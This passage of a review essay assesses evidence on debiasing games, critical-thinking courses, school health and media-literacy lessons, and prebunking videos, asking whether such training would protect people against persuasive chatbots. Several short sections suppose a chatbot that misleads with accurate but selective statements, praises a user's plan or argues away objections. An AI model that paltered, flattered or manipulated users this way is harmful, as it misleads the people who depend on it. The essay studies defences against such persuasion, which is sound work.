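The coders also rated how much each student had used temperature, which is the key to the case, and found no significant difference between the groups. If training had led students to discover the danger of the cold, we might expect them to have written about it more. But the rating didn't distinguish good uses of temperature from bad ones, so both groups may have mentioned it equally often while the trained students understood it better.

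### What the reviews add

Korteling and colleagues searched for experiments that tested debiasing at least two weeks after the training, or tested whether it transferred to realistic decisions in a different field. Of 52 papers, only 12 qualified. Eleven of these were about games or videos, and the biases they covered overlapped considerably. Most found that the benefits of games lasted for the two or three months of the study. Only the HEC experiment met their standard for transfer. They concluded that there was too little evidence to say that such training substantially improves decisions in real life.

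The critics misread the 19% as the share of students who had shown transfer, and called it low. Their more serious objection is that the students may have learned a "trick", which is to look for disconfirming evidence when they have a hypothesis to test, without becoming any less inclined to favour their own beliefs. That seems plausible, because the HEC students had no long-held beliefs about racing engines. But the trick carried over from cake recipes to an engine failure, so it is worth learning even if it doesn't help people with their political convictions.

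*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), a larger review, is cautiously positive about debiasing lessons in general. It covered 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants and found a small average effect of 0.26 on a scale similar to Cohen's *d* (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the benefits reach decisions outside the classroom. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an essay by members of the review team, reports that games did better than lectures but that confirmation bias proved "almost impossible to budge". The results for *Missing* therefore look like an exception, perhaps because of the practice and personal feedback.

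A later study by some of the same researchers doesn't settle whether the HEC result would repeat. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained experts who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for a European government, along with a group of master's students. Confirmation bias fell in both groups. But here the racing case was part of the lesson, along with a 15-minute lecture, and participants answered test questions immediately afterwards. The study had no untrained group. After the training, the analysts still showed confirmation bias on more than a third of the questions.

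The evidence is more encouraging for a different error, the causal illusion, in which people see cause and effect where there is none. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* found that high school students who had taken a debiasing lesson were still less prone to the illusion six months later, on a task with a different set-up and content. The researchers caution that this result needs testing on a wider range of tasks.

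### From a racing case to a chatbot

The racing case resembles a conversation with a persuasive AI because nobody reminded the students to watch for bias, and the story drew them towards an attractive but wrong conclusion. The first graph works like paltering, since every point on it is accurate but the context needed to interpret it is elsewhere.

At HEC, though, the missing context was in the same set of papers, and the case was a written text that couldn't respond to students. If a student had asked a persuasive chatbot whether the engines had ever survived a cold race, it could have fluently explained why that didn't matter and given several new reasons to go ahead.

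The clearest change in the trained students' justifications was that they gave fewer arguments for the tempting option. That helps when people are talking themselves into a mistake, but it may help less against a chatbot, which supplies the arguments itself. The user then needs counterarguments, which the training didn't clearly increase.

Whether less confirmation bias protects people also depends on which side the chatbot takes. Someone who has learned to welcome evidence against their own view might be easier to persuade when a chatbot attacks that view, which is good if the chatbot is right but bad if it is misleading them. The game's lesson is more relevant when a chatbot agrees with its user, for instance by praising a business plan and listing reasons it will succeed. A user who then asks what would make the plan fail is doing what the game teaches, but no one has yet tested the game's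 players in such a conversation.

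## Critical-thinking courses in colleges and schools

Players finished the debiasing game in under two hours. A critical-thinking course lasts weeks or months, so a teacher can return to the same rule many times and show how it applies to crime, medicine and money. The repetition ought to help students notice when a rule is relevant, which most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to do. But psychologists have long disagreed about whether anyone can teach thinking as a general skill.

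### Rules that cross subjects

The psychologist Daniel Willingham, the best-known sceptic, argues in *Critical Thinking* that how people think depends on what they know. Students who are often told to look at an issue from several perspectives will learn that they should, but they can't do it if they know little about the issue. A reader of the bus-lane argument would have the same problem.

Willingham accepts that students can learn a strategy for a particular kind of problem. His later *American Educator* column, *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?*, describes students who learned principles of critical thinking and then evaluated psychological evidence better than students who had learned about memory. He finds this unsurprising, because the students were tested on the kind of problem they had practised a strategy for. The evidence on transfer to new kinds of problem is less encouraging.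 According to the broadcaster KQED, Willingham therefore recommends teaching small, specific skills within each subject. For instance, history students should ask who wrote a document and whether other sources support it, but these questions matter much less in a science lesson.

Some rules do apply in many subjects, though. Small samples are less reliable than large ones whether they consist of patients or football matches. In *The effects of statistical training on thinking about everyday problems* (1986), Fong, Krantz and Nisbett provided the first strong evidence that people can learn such a rule in one setting and use it in another. In one experiment, they questioned students from a statistics course in what appeared to be an opinion survey about sport. They asked, for example, why players who have a brilliant first season often do worse in their second. A good statistical answer is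 that a brilliant season usually involves some luck, which is unlikely to repeat itself.

The course made students more likely to give answers of this kind. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, by Bishop, Feltz and Conway, reports effect sizes of *d* = 0.48 for one question and 0.42 for another. The improvement was moderate, but students showed it on a survey that was very different from a statistics exam and did not remind them of their course.

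Reviews give mixed support for teaching critical thinking. *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Abrami et al., 2015) found that instruction helps modestly on average. In *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), Huber and Kuncel found that students improve during college, but doubted that extra teaching of general critical thinking adds much in the long run. Both reviews relied on tests of critical thinking, so they provide little evidence about what students do when somebody is trying to persuade them.

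### A semester on five rules

Bishop and colleagues also ran their own field experiment with 397 students in introductory philosophy courses at a large American university. Of these, 113 took one of two critical-thinking classes, and the other 284 took classes in general or moral philosophy that didn't teach the rules in question.

The critical-thinking teacher introduced each rule with a case so easy that almost everyone applied the rule unprompted. In one example, someone eats a chocolate bar, gets spots the next day and blames the chocolate, and students quickly see that this proves very little. The teacher then asked them to commit to the rule and gave them a rhyme to remember it by, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses."

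For the rest of the semester, students worked on cases where people tend to forget the rules. They might discuss whether the death penalty deters murder, which many people decide by ideology, or whether an exercise programme works, which many decide from personal experience. The teacher mixed the problems so that students had to practise recognising for themselves which rule applied. When they missed one, the teacher reminded them of the easy case they had already agreed on.

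At the start and end of the semester, students read five short arguments that each broke one of the rules. In one, Moldova passes a law against crime, crime falls by 3% over the next two years, and the conclusion is that the law worked. Students rated how much reason the facts gave them to accept the conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). Sixteen months later, 94 of them rated five new arguments. Lower ratings are better in this table.

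| Rule | Trained, end of course | Untrained, end of course | Trained, 16 months later | Untrained, 16 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correlation alone doesn't show a cause | 2.73 | 4.65 | 3.39 | 4.98 |
| Extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones | 2.04 | 4.96 | 3.18 | 4.25 |
| Costs you can't recover are no reason to carry on | 1.41 | 5.55 | 1.86 | 4.17 |
| Compare an option with the best alternative | 2.24 | 5.65 | 2.32 | 4.95 |
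| Chance events don't make up for earlier runs of luck | 2.15 | 2.66 | 1.86 | 2.52 |

The two groups started almost level. By the end of the course, the effects on the first four rules ranged from *d* = 0.91 to 2.01, which is very large for any kind of teaching. There was no clear effect on the fifth rule, probably because students already did well on that question before the course.

Bishop and colleagues report that effects above 0.80 lasted at least 16 months. Their figures for the students they followed that long, 0.83 to 1.06, combine all three tests, so they include the big improvement at the end of the course. Dividing the gap between the groups on the final test alone by the spread of their ratings gives about 1.0 for causes, 0.6 for extreme results, 1.3 for unrecoverable costs and 1.5 for alternatives. Three of the four effects were therefore still large, but the effect for extreme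 results was below the reported 0.80.

The researchers also checked whether the course had simply made students doubt everything. They included two sound arguments, one of which repeated the Moldovan story and added that crime had fallen by only 1% in similar countries without such a law. Trained students rated this version well above the flawed one (3.97 against 2.73), while untrained students rated it slightly below (4.24 against 4.65). At the end of the course, trained students were better than untrained students at telling the sound argument from the flawed one, and they rated the sound one only slightly lower than untrained students did.

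After 16 months, the results for causal arguments were weaker. Trained students rated a sound argument 3.68 and a flawed one 3.39, so they barely distinguished between them. Untrained students still preferred the flawed argument, 4.98 to 4.17. The later arguments were about different subjects (a ban on unhealthy cooking oils and a set of pollution rules), so the comparison over time is less exact. Trained students also rated the other sound argument lower than untrained students (5.57 against 6.27). Bishop and colleagues say they can't tell whether this reflects excessive scepticism or a healthy loss of overconfidence.

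The later questions tested far transfer in time and fairly far transfer in content, but near transfer in almost everything else. The delay was long and the subjects were new. One question asked whether the lives and money a country had already lost in a war were a reason to keep fighting. But the format was the same, and the invitation came from the researchers, one of whom had taught the critical-thinking classes. Students also knew they were supposed to judge an argument, which is itself a strong cue to use the skill.

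The researchers didn't randomly assign students to classes or preregister the study. The similar starting scores make it unlikely that the critical-thinking students were simply better reasoners, though they may have been keener to learn. Only 28 trained students answered the final questions, and each test had just one question per rule. An earlier study of 395 students by the same researchers found the same pattern up to 19 weeks after the course, which makes a fluke less likely.

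### Health claims in East African schools

Much larger randomised trials have tested critical-thinking lessons for children. The Informed Health Choices project teaches them to assess claims about what improves or harms their health. In *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (2017), Nsangi and colleagues randomly assigned 120 primary schools in central Uganda either to teach the lessons or to carry on as usual. After a two-day workshop, teachers gave nine 80-minute lessons to children aged 10 to 12.

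The textbook used a comic-book story to explain 12 ideas. Children learned, for example, that one person's experience is a poor guide to what a treatment does, that a fair test needs a comparison, and that people with something to gain may make misleading claims. They then did practice exercises in class.

A later version for secondary schools in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda taught nine ideas in ten 40-minute lessons. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) combined three randomised trials of this version, with 244 schools and 11,344 students. In both versions, students took a multiple-choice test at the end of the term and again a year later, and had to answer about half the questions correctly to pass.

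| | Passed at end of term, with lessons | Passed at end of term, without | Passed a year later, with lessons | Passed a year later, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary schools | 69% | 27% | 80% | 51% |
| Secondary schools | 58% | 26% | 53% | 29% |

Both versions still had a substantial effect after a year. The gap between primary schools with and without the lessons narrowed because children who hadn't had the lessons improved even more than those who had. In the one-year follow-up, *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention*, Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2020) considered several explanations, including practice from taking the same test twice, but found none convincing.

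Many children also missed the second test. In the primary trial, 62% of children enrolled in schools with the lessons took it, and 45% in the other schools did. Under the most pessimistic assumption about the missing children, the lessons still raised the average score by 6.4 percentage points, compared with 16.7 in the main analysis.

The primary test also included two questions on an idea that wasn't in the lessons, that someone can get better after a treatment without the treatment being the cause. A year later, 36% of children who had taken the lessons answered both correctly, compared with 27% of the others. This gain was near the low end of the gains for the ideas that teachers had taught. It suggests that children applied some of what they learned to a new idea, though that idea is closely related to the lesson on comparisons.

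In the secondary schools, Chesire and colleagues also used a test closer to daily life. They asked ten randomly chosen students from each school to recall a health claim they had come across in the past week, say what it was based on, and judge how reliable it was. Students moved on only if they got the current step right. In the schools with lessons, 23% completed every step, compared with about 12% in the others, but most students who had taken the lessons still failed.

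The researchers then asked whether the students would follow the advice in the claim, and why. The students' reasons hardly differed between the two groups. Among those who had taken the lessons, 42% mentioned the reliability of the claim, compared with 34% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Personal experience remained by far the most common reason in both groups. The results from the primary schools are similar. A year after the lessons, 54% of the children who had taken them said they had thought about the basis of the last treatment claim they heard, compared with 49% of the others, which could also be due to chance.

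Students became better at judging claims when an examiner asked them to, but the researchers found much weaker evidence that they used this skill when deciding what to do. The diary questions were new and unvalidated, so they may have missed some real changes.

Chesire and colleagues checked whether the lessons did harm, which is unusual. About half of the teachers had seen students rely on claims that the lessons had used as examples of unreliable ones. Presumably the students remembered the claims but forgot what was wrong with them. Any course that shows people examples of manipulation runs a similar risk.

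### Media literacy in Bihar

A trial in India tested whether such lessons can also help with a subject they don't cover. For *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) worked with a government agency in Bihar, India's poorest state, and recruited 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 from 583 villages. They randomly chose about half of the villages for a course on misinformation. Students in the other villages took conversational English classes, so both groups spent time with a teacher and earned a certificate.

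The misinformation course had four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks, with homework in between. Students learned what misinformation is and what harm it can do, how confirmation bias works, and how to check a source before sharing a story. In the last session, they acted out a family dinner where a parent repeats a false health claim and the child has to respond tactfully. All the examples were about health.

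A few weeks after the course, students judged four true and four false health stories, only two of which had come up in class. Discernment was 0.32 standard deviations higher in the villages that received the course. This average includes everyone assigned to the course, though only about half attended all four sessions. The students also became better at choosing which stories to share and which sources to trust, by 0.21 standard deviations each.

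Most of the gain came from students believing fewer false stories. At first, they also believed true stories slightly less, but that effect had disappeared four months later, when Amar and colleagues phoned a random subset of 2,059 students. The gain in discernment on health stories was still 0.26.

In the same phone calls, students judged political stories that had spread during India's 2024 general election. Although the course had deliberately avoided politics, students assigned to it were better than the others at telling true political stories from false ones, by 0.31 standard deviations, with almost no change in how much they believed the true ones. People often resist correction on politics, so this is some of the best evidence that a classroom course can carry over to a new topic. But viral political stories have a lot in common with viral health stories, such as emotional language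 and vague sources, so Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected some transfer.

The course also helped students' parents, who were 0.27 standard deviations better at judging health stories than other parents. Amar and colleagues suggest that the homework and summary sheets students took home may have started conversations. They found no reliable effect on the parents in other areas.

Students got better at judging news stories but not at answering questions about the biases the course had explained. As with the video in *Debiasing Decisions*, a test of definitions would have been a poor measure of whether the teaching worked.

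There is little evidence here too that behaviour changed. Students could enter a lottery for a subscription to either a serious newspaper or an entertainment magazine, and could volunteer as "truth ambassadors" to help the local government correct rumours. The course had no overall effect on these choices. Boys became more willing to act against misinformation but girls didn't, perhaps because it is harder for girls in Bihar to take on a public role or contradict people.

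The researchers recruited the teachers of the misinformation course and the English teachers separately, so part of the effect could come from better teaching. Better teaching would more easily explain a general improvement in reasoning than a specific improvement with false stories, but the trial can't rule it out.

### What the successful courses have in common

The courses that worked all taught rules or questions that students could apply to many cases, and gave them a lot of practice. A question like "Compared with what?" is easy to remember and applies to a cough medicine as well as a crime law, while "Think critically" gives students nothing specific to do. This partly answers Willingham, because a good question can show people what they don't know, but they still need enough knowledge of the subject, or a good enough source, to find the answer.

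Practice seems to help the skill last. The Ugandan project also made a podcast for parents that explained nine ideas of the same kind through short stories, and research assistants played it to them on weekly visits. Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast*, found that the share of these parents who passed the test fell by a third within a year, to 47%. The pass rate was 40% among parents who had heard ordinary health announcements instead. Among the primary school children, the pass rate rose over a similar period. Parents and children differ in many ways, but the podcast's makers also think more active practice would have helped.

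The best evidence on duration comes from Bihar. Badrinathan's earlier *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* tested an hour of face-to-face media-literacy training there with 1,224 people during the 2019 election, and the training had no effect. In the later trial, benefits appeared only among students who attended at least two sessions, or three for most outcomes. Comparing students by attendance is biased, since more motivated students probably came more often. The two Bihar studies also differed in participants' ages and lesson content.

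None of these trials varied one ingredient while holding the others constant, so we don't know how much each contributes. Finding out would be useful because long courses are expensive. Amar and colleagues put the full cost of theirs at $4.84 per student in India, but a semester of college teaching costs far more. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the Bihar team's next step is a study in Brazilian public schools that compares two ways of teaching media literacy.

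### A question to put to a chatbot

None of these trials tested a persuasive chatbot. Their questions mostly asked participants to judge one short claim at a time. A chatbot's user faces many claims at once while thinking about a decision, such as which medicine to buy.

Still, some of the rules suit the problem well. When a chatbot misleads people with true statements, it often leaves out a comparison. In the bus lane case, asking "compared with what?" leads naturally to the bus journeys. Someone whose chatbot recommends an insurance policy could ask what the best alternative costs. The same chatbot may answer with another one-sided comparison, so they would do better to check another source.

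The weak results on behaviour are a bigger worry. The East African students became much better at judging health claims, but their reasons for acting on those claims were much the same as everyone else's. A chatbot user could likewise decide that the case for a medicine is weak and still buy it because it seemed to work for a friend.

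## Prebunking games and videos against misinformation

The misinformation course in Bihar needed four long sessions and a teacher for every class, whereas a prebunking video lasts two minutes at most and a platform can show it to millions of people as an advert. The theory behind these videos is much older than social media.

McGuire studied beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He thought these beliefs would be easy to overturn, because people who have never heard an objection have never practised answering one. In his theory, the warning in an inoculation creates a sense of threat that motivates people to prepare a defence, and the refuted weak arguments give them material for it. In his experiments, inoculation protected people better than giving them more reasons to hold the belief.

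McGuire found that such lessons also helped people resist attacks on their beliefs that used arguments they hadn't seen refuted, an effect researchers call umbrella protection. Without it, a teacher would have to predict every argument in advance. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010) combined 54 tests of inoculation and found no significant difference in protection between lessons that refuted the same arguments as the later attack and lessons that refuted different ones.

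This is fairly good evidence that practice defending a belief against some arguments helps people resist new arguments against the same belief. We can't conclude that people who practised defending toothbrushing would also do better when someone attacks vaccination. Banas and Rains also found no clear sign that people who felt more threatened resisted more, which is a problem for the half of McGuire's theory that says threat motivates resistance.

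### From claims to techniques

More recent prebunking mostly teaches people about manipulation techniques rather than particular claims. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) explain that it is often hard to establish what is true, especially in politics, but very different pieces of misinformation use the same few tricks. Someone who knows what a false dilemma is doesn't need to be warned about each example in advance. In Thorndike and Woodworth's terms, the trick is the element that the lesson and the new situation share.

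This could protect people much more broadly, but it also makes their task harder. McGuire's participants knew which belief they had to defend, whereas someone who has watched a video about false dilemmas must first notice one in a post that could be about any subject.

The best-known prebunking game is *Bad News*, a free browser game that more than a million people have played. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) describe it in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. The player takes the role of someone who spreads fake news and tries to gain followers without losing all credibility. Over about 15 minutes, the player earns a badge for each of six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, inventing conspiracies, discrediting opponents and trolling. A shorter game, *Go Viral!*, covers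 three techniques used in misinformation about COVID-19.

Roozenbeek and colleagues worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to make five animated videos of about 90 seconds each. Each video warns viewers that they may encounter a manipulation technique, explains what is wrong with it, and gives a harmless example, such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*. In six experiments, 6,464 Americans watched either one of these videos or a video about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts, some manipulative and some neutral. The table shows how much each video widened the gap between ratings of manipulative and neutral posts in the first five experiments, measured as Cohen's *d*.

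| Technique taught | Recognising the technique | Judging what to trust | Choosing what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| False dilemmas | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

For every video, the effect on trust was at most about half the effect on recognition. The three smallest effects in the table (0.10, 0.10 and 0.11) could be due to chance. "Sharing" here means what people said they would share, since nobody posted anything.

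Asking people whether each post was manipulative strongly reminded them of what they had just learned. In the sixth experiment, the researchers repeated the test of the emotional-language video and varied the order of the questions, so that some people always decided whether they would share a post before they rated it for manipulation. The order made no meaningful difference. But everyone rated ten posts, so after the first one they all knew they would be asked about manipulation.

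### Adverts on YouTube, Instagram and X

Roozenbeek and colleagues next paid to run two of the videos as adverts on YouTube. About 967,000 American users watched at least 30 seconds of one. Within a day (after a median of 18.4 hours), YouTube showed some of them a single headline, such as one claiming that we must either improve education or deal with crime, and asked which technique, if any, it contained. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who hadn't seen a video.

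Viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often. The effect was 0.09 on Cohen's *h*, which compares two percentages and can be read much like *d*. This was just below 0.10, the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance they would consider large enough to matter. The video on false dilemmas had a larger effect (0.13) than the one on emotional language (0.05). The comparison may slightly favour the videos, because people who skipped the advert never entered the viewing group, while the other group wasn't filtered this way. Each view cost five cents, though, so even a small benefit could be worth the money.

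A study on Instagram, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026), produced a much larger figure. The researchers showed a 19-second video about scaremongering to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. The video's example was an invented headline linking yoga to "terrifying full body cancer". One to ten days later, a poll in the users' feeds asked which technique a headline used, with two possible answers. Of the people who had watched the video, 59.6% answered correctly, compared with 38.2% of those who hadn't. In a second poll five months later, the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%.

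These results come from far fewer people than the headline number, since only 806 users answered the first poll and 676 the second. A bigger problem is that the two groups were selected differently. The viewing group included only people who had watched at least half of the video, roughly one in eight of those Instagram showed it to. The comparison group was a broad set of users born in April, July or October. People who keep watching an advert about manipulation are probably more interested in the subject than the average user, and might have done better in the poll even without the video.

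The effect did not fade over five months, which fits this explanation, since lessons wear off but differences in people's interests mostly don't. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge the self-selection, and suggest that a lesson about a single technique may be easier to remember. The YouTube figure is still the safer estimate of such an advert's effect.

Both polls measured recognition. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the videos change behaviour by running the emotional-language video as an advert on Twitter, now X, and tracking what people posted. The study drew on a pool of 967,640 accounts and found no meaningful change in emotional posts or links to unreliable news sites. But Twitter's advertising system matched the researchers' list of users so loosely that at most 7.5% of the people tracked had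 seen the video, and the researchers couldn't tell which ones. The experiment would probably have found no effect even if the video had worked on everyone who watched it.

The researchers more usefully explain why a video that works might still have little effect on sharing. Most people who share misinformation do so for political reasons or out of habit, so learning to spot a trick won't stop them. The advert can only stop the rest if they watch it to the end, see a manipulative post while they still remember the lesson, and are about to share it. Few people will meet all these conditions. They also mention a quiz by Lees and colleagues about spotting internet trolls. People who took it retweeted less for a week afterwards, but they retweeted less of everything.

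Experiments with imitation social media feeds let researchers know who saw what, and their results are mixed. *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023) tested 2,430 people in the UK and found that inoculation reduced engagement with real misinformation posts, and reduced it more than labelling posts as false did. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) found less benefit. It argues that most earlier tests told people to look for a manipulation technique, so it was unclear whether people would notice one unprompted while scrolling, the same question that Gick and Holyoak raised with the tumour puzzle.

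### The dispute over scepticism

The YouTube and Instagram polls used only manipulative headlines, so they can't show whether prebunking makes people better at telling manipulative headlines from others or more sceptical in general. Researchers disagree about which effect it has.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham started the argument by reanalysing five published papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. Most of the original researchers had focused on how much less people believed fake news after playing. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used ratings of both true and fake news to separate discrimination, the ability to tell the two apart, from general scepticism. Their measures serve the same purpose as *d′* and *c* but require fewer assumptions. The discrimination score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement, and the scepticism score runs from −1 for people who call everything true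 to 1 for people who call everything false.

| Group | People | Discrimination, before and after | Scepticism, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, players on its website | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, experiment | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Comparison group in that experiment | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| *Go Viral!*, experiment | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
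| Comparison group in that experiment | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

The game players clearly became more sceptical. Their ability to tell true from false improved little or not at all, and any improvement in the *Go Viral!* experiment also appeared among people who had played *Tetris* instead. The website players' gain may come from the choice of headlines, because the true ones had been major news stories that many players would have known, while the researchers had made up the false ones.

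The second and third rows come from the same experiment and show how much the choice of measure matters. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) reported an effect of *d* = 0.60 on judgements of fake headlines, but omitted the ratings of true headlines collected in the experiment. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham included those ratings, players were no better at telling true headlines from fake ones than before they played.

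Supporters of prebunking had already noticed that the games sometimes lowered belief in true news, but they thought the drop was small and variable enough to come from the particular headlines used. They answered the critics with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) applied the critics' general approach to 33 experiments with 37,025 people. It found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical overall.

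That is a strong reply, but the psychologist Tom Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as fake posts that are unrealistically easy to spot once people know the signs, adding more experiments with the same flaw doesn't help. Stafford still moved towards thinking that prebunking works, but he notes that an independent experiment by Hoes and colleagues found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling true information from false.

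The result that most troubled the critics came from an Indian study of 1,002 people by Iyengar and colleagues, in which *Bad News* improved discrimination (*d* = 0.45). But everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set might have been easier. The critics repeated the test in *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) with 150 Indian participants, half of whom got the sets in reverse order. Neither discrimination (0.73 before the game, 0.72 after) nor scepticism changed significantly.

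This test had no comparison group, each participant rated only eight headlines before the game and eight after it, and 150 people are too few to detect a very small benefit. Several other experiments that Seabrooke and colleagues list did find tiny improvements in discrimination, with *d* between 0.06 and 0.19. A benefit of that size could easily go undetected in a single small experiment but show up when researchers combine 33 of them. That would explain why the two sides differ on discrimination, but their results on scepticism would still conflict.

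Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that the game might do so little partly because it gives players plenty of practice with fake news but almost none with true news. Some of the signs it teaches, such as polarising language, are also common in reputable newspapers. And people seem to judge headlines largely by intuition, which explicit rules may not improve. Seabrooke and colleagues think practice with feedback on many true and false examples might work better, although the one test of feedback exercises after *Bad News* that they describe in detail improved discrimination by only 0.06.

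Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a right answer. In the video experiments, people did well if they trusted manipulative posts less than neutral ones, whether or not the manipulative posts were false. The critics want people to tell true from false. These are different skills, because emotional language can appear in true warnings and be absent from false claims.

In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) ran five studies with 7,286 people, using true and false headlines, some with emotional manipulation and some without. The prebunking lesson helped people recognise emotional manipulation, but it helped them tell true headlines from false ones only when the researchers combined it with an accuracy prompt, a reminder to think about whether a headline is true.

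Supporters can fairly reply that they never claimed prebunking would teach people to tell true claims from false ones. Van der Linden and colleagues say that it makes people aware of attempts to play on their feelings and leaves them to judge the facts. People then need other help to judge the facts. The accuracy prompt supplied that help, but someone has to provide the prompt each time.

Trials of newer games have had mixed results. Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*, ran three preregistered trials of a game called *Bad Vaxx* with 2,326 people, who became better at telling vaccine misinformation from other content. *Effectiveness of an online vaccine misinformation game for Arabic-speaking Australians* (2026), a randomised trial, compared another vaccine game, *Cranky Uncle*,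 with an unrelated video on climate change. It found no clinically significant difference in discernment, attitudes to vaccines or trust in institutions.

### Forgetting and booster lessons

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how long the effects of prebunking last. Its five preregistered experiments tested 11,759 Americans straight after the lesson, about 10 days later and about 30 days later. The animal-advocacy research group Faunalytics gives the main results in *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*.

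*Bad News* no longer had a statistically significant effect after nine days. A text about the scientific consensus on climate change still seemed to have a weak effect after a month, but the evidence was inconclusive. In the last video experiment, people who had watched the lesson on emotional language were still clearly better at spotting manipulative posts after 30 days. A 30-second version worked as well as one lasting nearly two minutes. For all three kinds of lesson, most of the decline in effect came in the first few days.

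Some people had a booster lesson after about 10 days. For the videos, the researchers compared three boosters: one repeated the original video, one reviewed how to spot the technique, and one only repeated the warning about misinformation. People who had the booster on spotting the technique kept all of the original effect at 30 days, compared with about 86% for the other two. Memory of the lesson also predicted resistance better than motivation did. Together with Banas and Rains's doubts about threat, these results suggest that people mainly need to remember what to look for, and that frightening them again about misinformation adds little.

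Up to 60% of participants in one of the experiments had dropped out by day 30, which makes some of these comparisons less reliable. The evidence on the emotional-language video is also inconsistent. In their Twitter paper, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues cite earlier research in which the video's effect faded within 48 hours.

Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) report in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* that the effects of *Bad News* can last up to 13 weeks if people get regular reminders. However, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed long-term experiments with the game and found that players had become much more sceptical but no better at telling true from fake, so some of the lasting effect may have been general doubt.

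### The same trick in an unrelated post

PERIL, an American research lab that studies extremism, directly tested whether people recognise a technique when it turns up in a different subject. For *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online* (2026), the lab randomly assigned more than 6,000 American adults to watch either a short video about an antisemitic narrative or nothing. One video explained how Holocaust deniers manufacture doubt by asking misleading questions about settled facts. Everyone then looked for the same technique in a post unrelated to antisemitism.

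| Technique and time of test | Recognised it, no video | Recognised it, after video |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactured doubt, straight away | 43% | 72% |
| Manufactured doubt, two weeks later | 58% | 72% |
| Manufactured doubt, 4½ weeks later | 63% | 75% |
| Scapegoating | 43% | 73% |
| False causation | 23% | 58% |
| Collective blame | 66% | 87% |

For every technique, what viewers learned carried over substantially to a new subject. According to PERIL, a stricter check showed that viewers weren't just calling everything manipulative, though the brief gives no figures. For manufactured doubt, the gap between viewers and non-viewers shrank from 29 points to 12 over the month because the non-viewers caught up. They may have learned from taking the test, or the less interested ones may have dropped out.

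After 4½ weeks, 57% of viewers couldn't remember the video, yet they still recognised the technique more often than people who had never watched the video. This seems to conflict slightly with the finding that memory matters most. But Maertens and colleagues tested memory of the lesson's content, and people can remember how a trick works after forgetting where they learned it.

The video on collective blame explains why it is wrong to hold all Jews responsible for what the Israeli government does. It raised viewers' recognition of the trick from 66% to 87%, but it also made them find the antisemitic claim slightly more credible. The increase in credibility appeared again when the researchers retested the video and when they tried a slightly different script. If they had measured only recognition, the researchers would have counted the video as a success. PERIL left it out of the set that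 went on to TikTok and Instagram.

PERIL's figures suggest that people can recognise a manipulation technique in a new subject when asked to look for it. They don't support its broader conclusion that inoculating people against one kind of hate helps inoculate them against all kinds. The comparison group watched no video, so a few points of the difference could come from having just paid attention to any video about manipulation.

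### Posts that can't reply

Nearly all of these experiments test people by showing them a headline or a short post and asking a question about it. The test may cover a new subject or come weeks after the game or video, but its format hardly changes. People can also tell from the question that there is something to find, whereas chatbot users get no such question.

A headline, like the racing case, also can't respond to objections. A user who points out a chatbot's false dilemma may get a fluent argument against the third option, and knowing the name of the technique won't help them judge that argument.

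## Phishing training in workplaces

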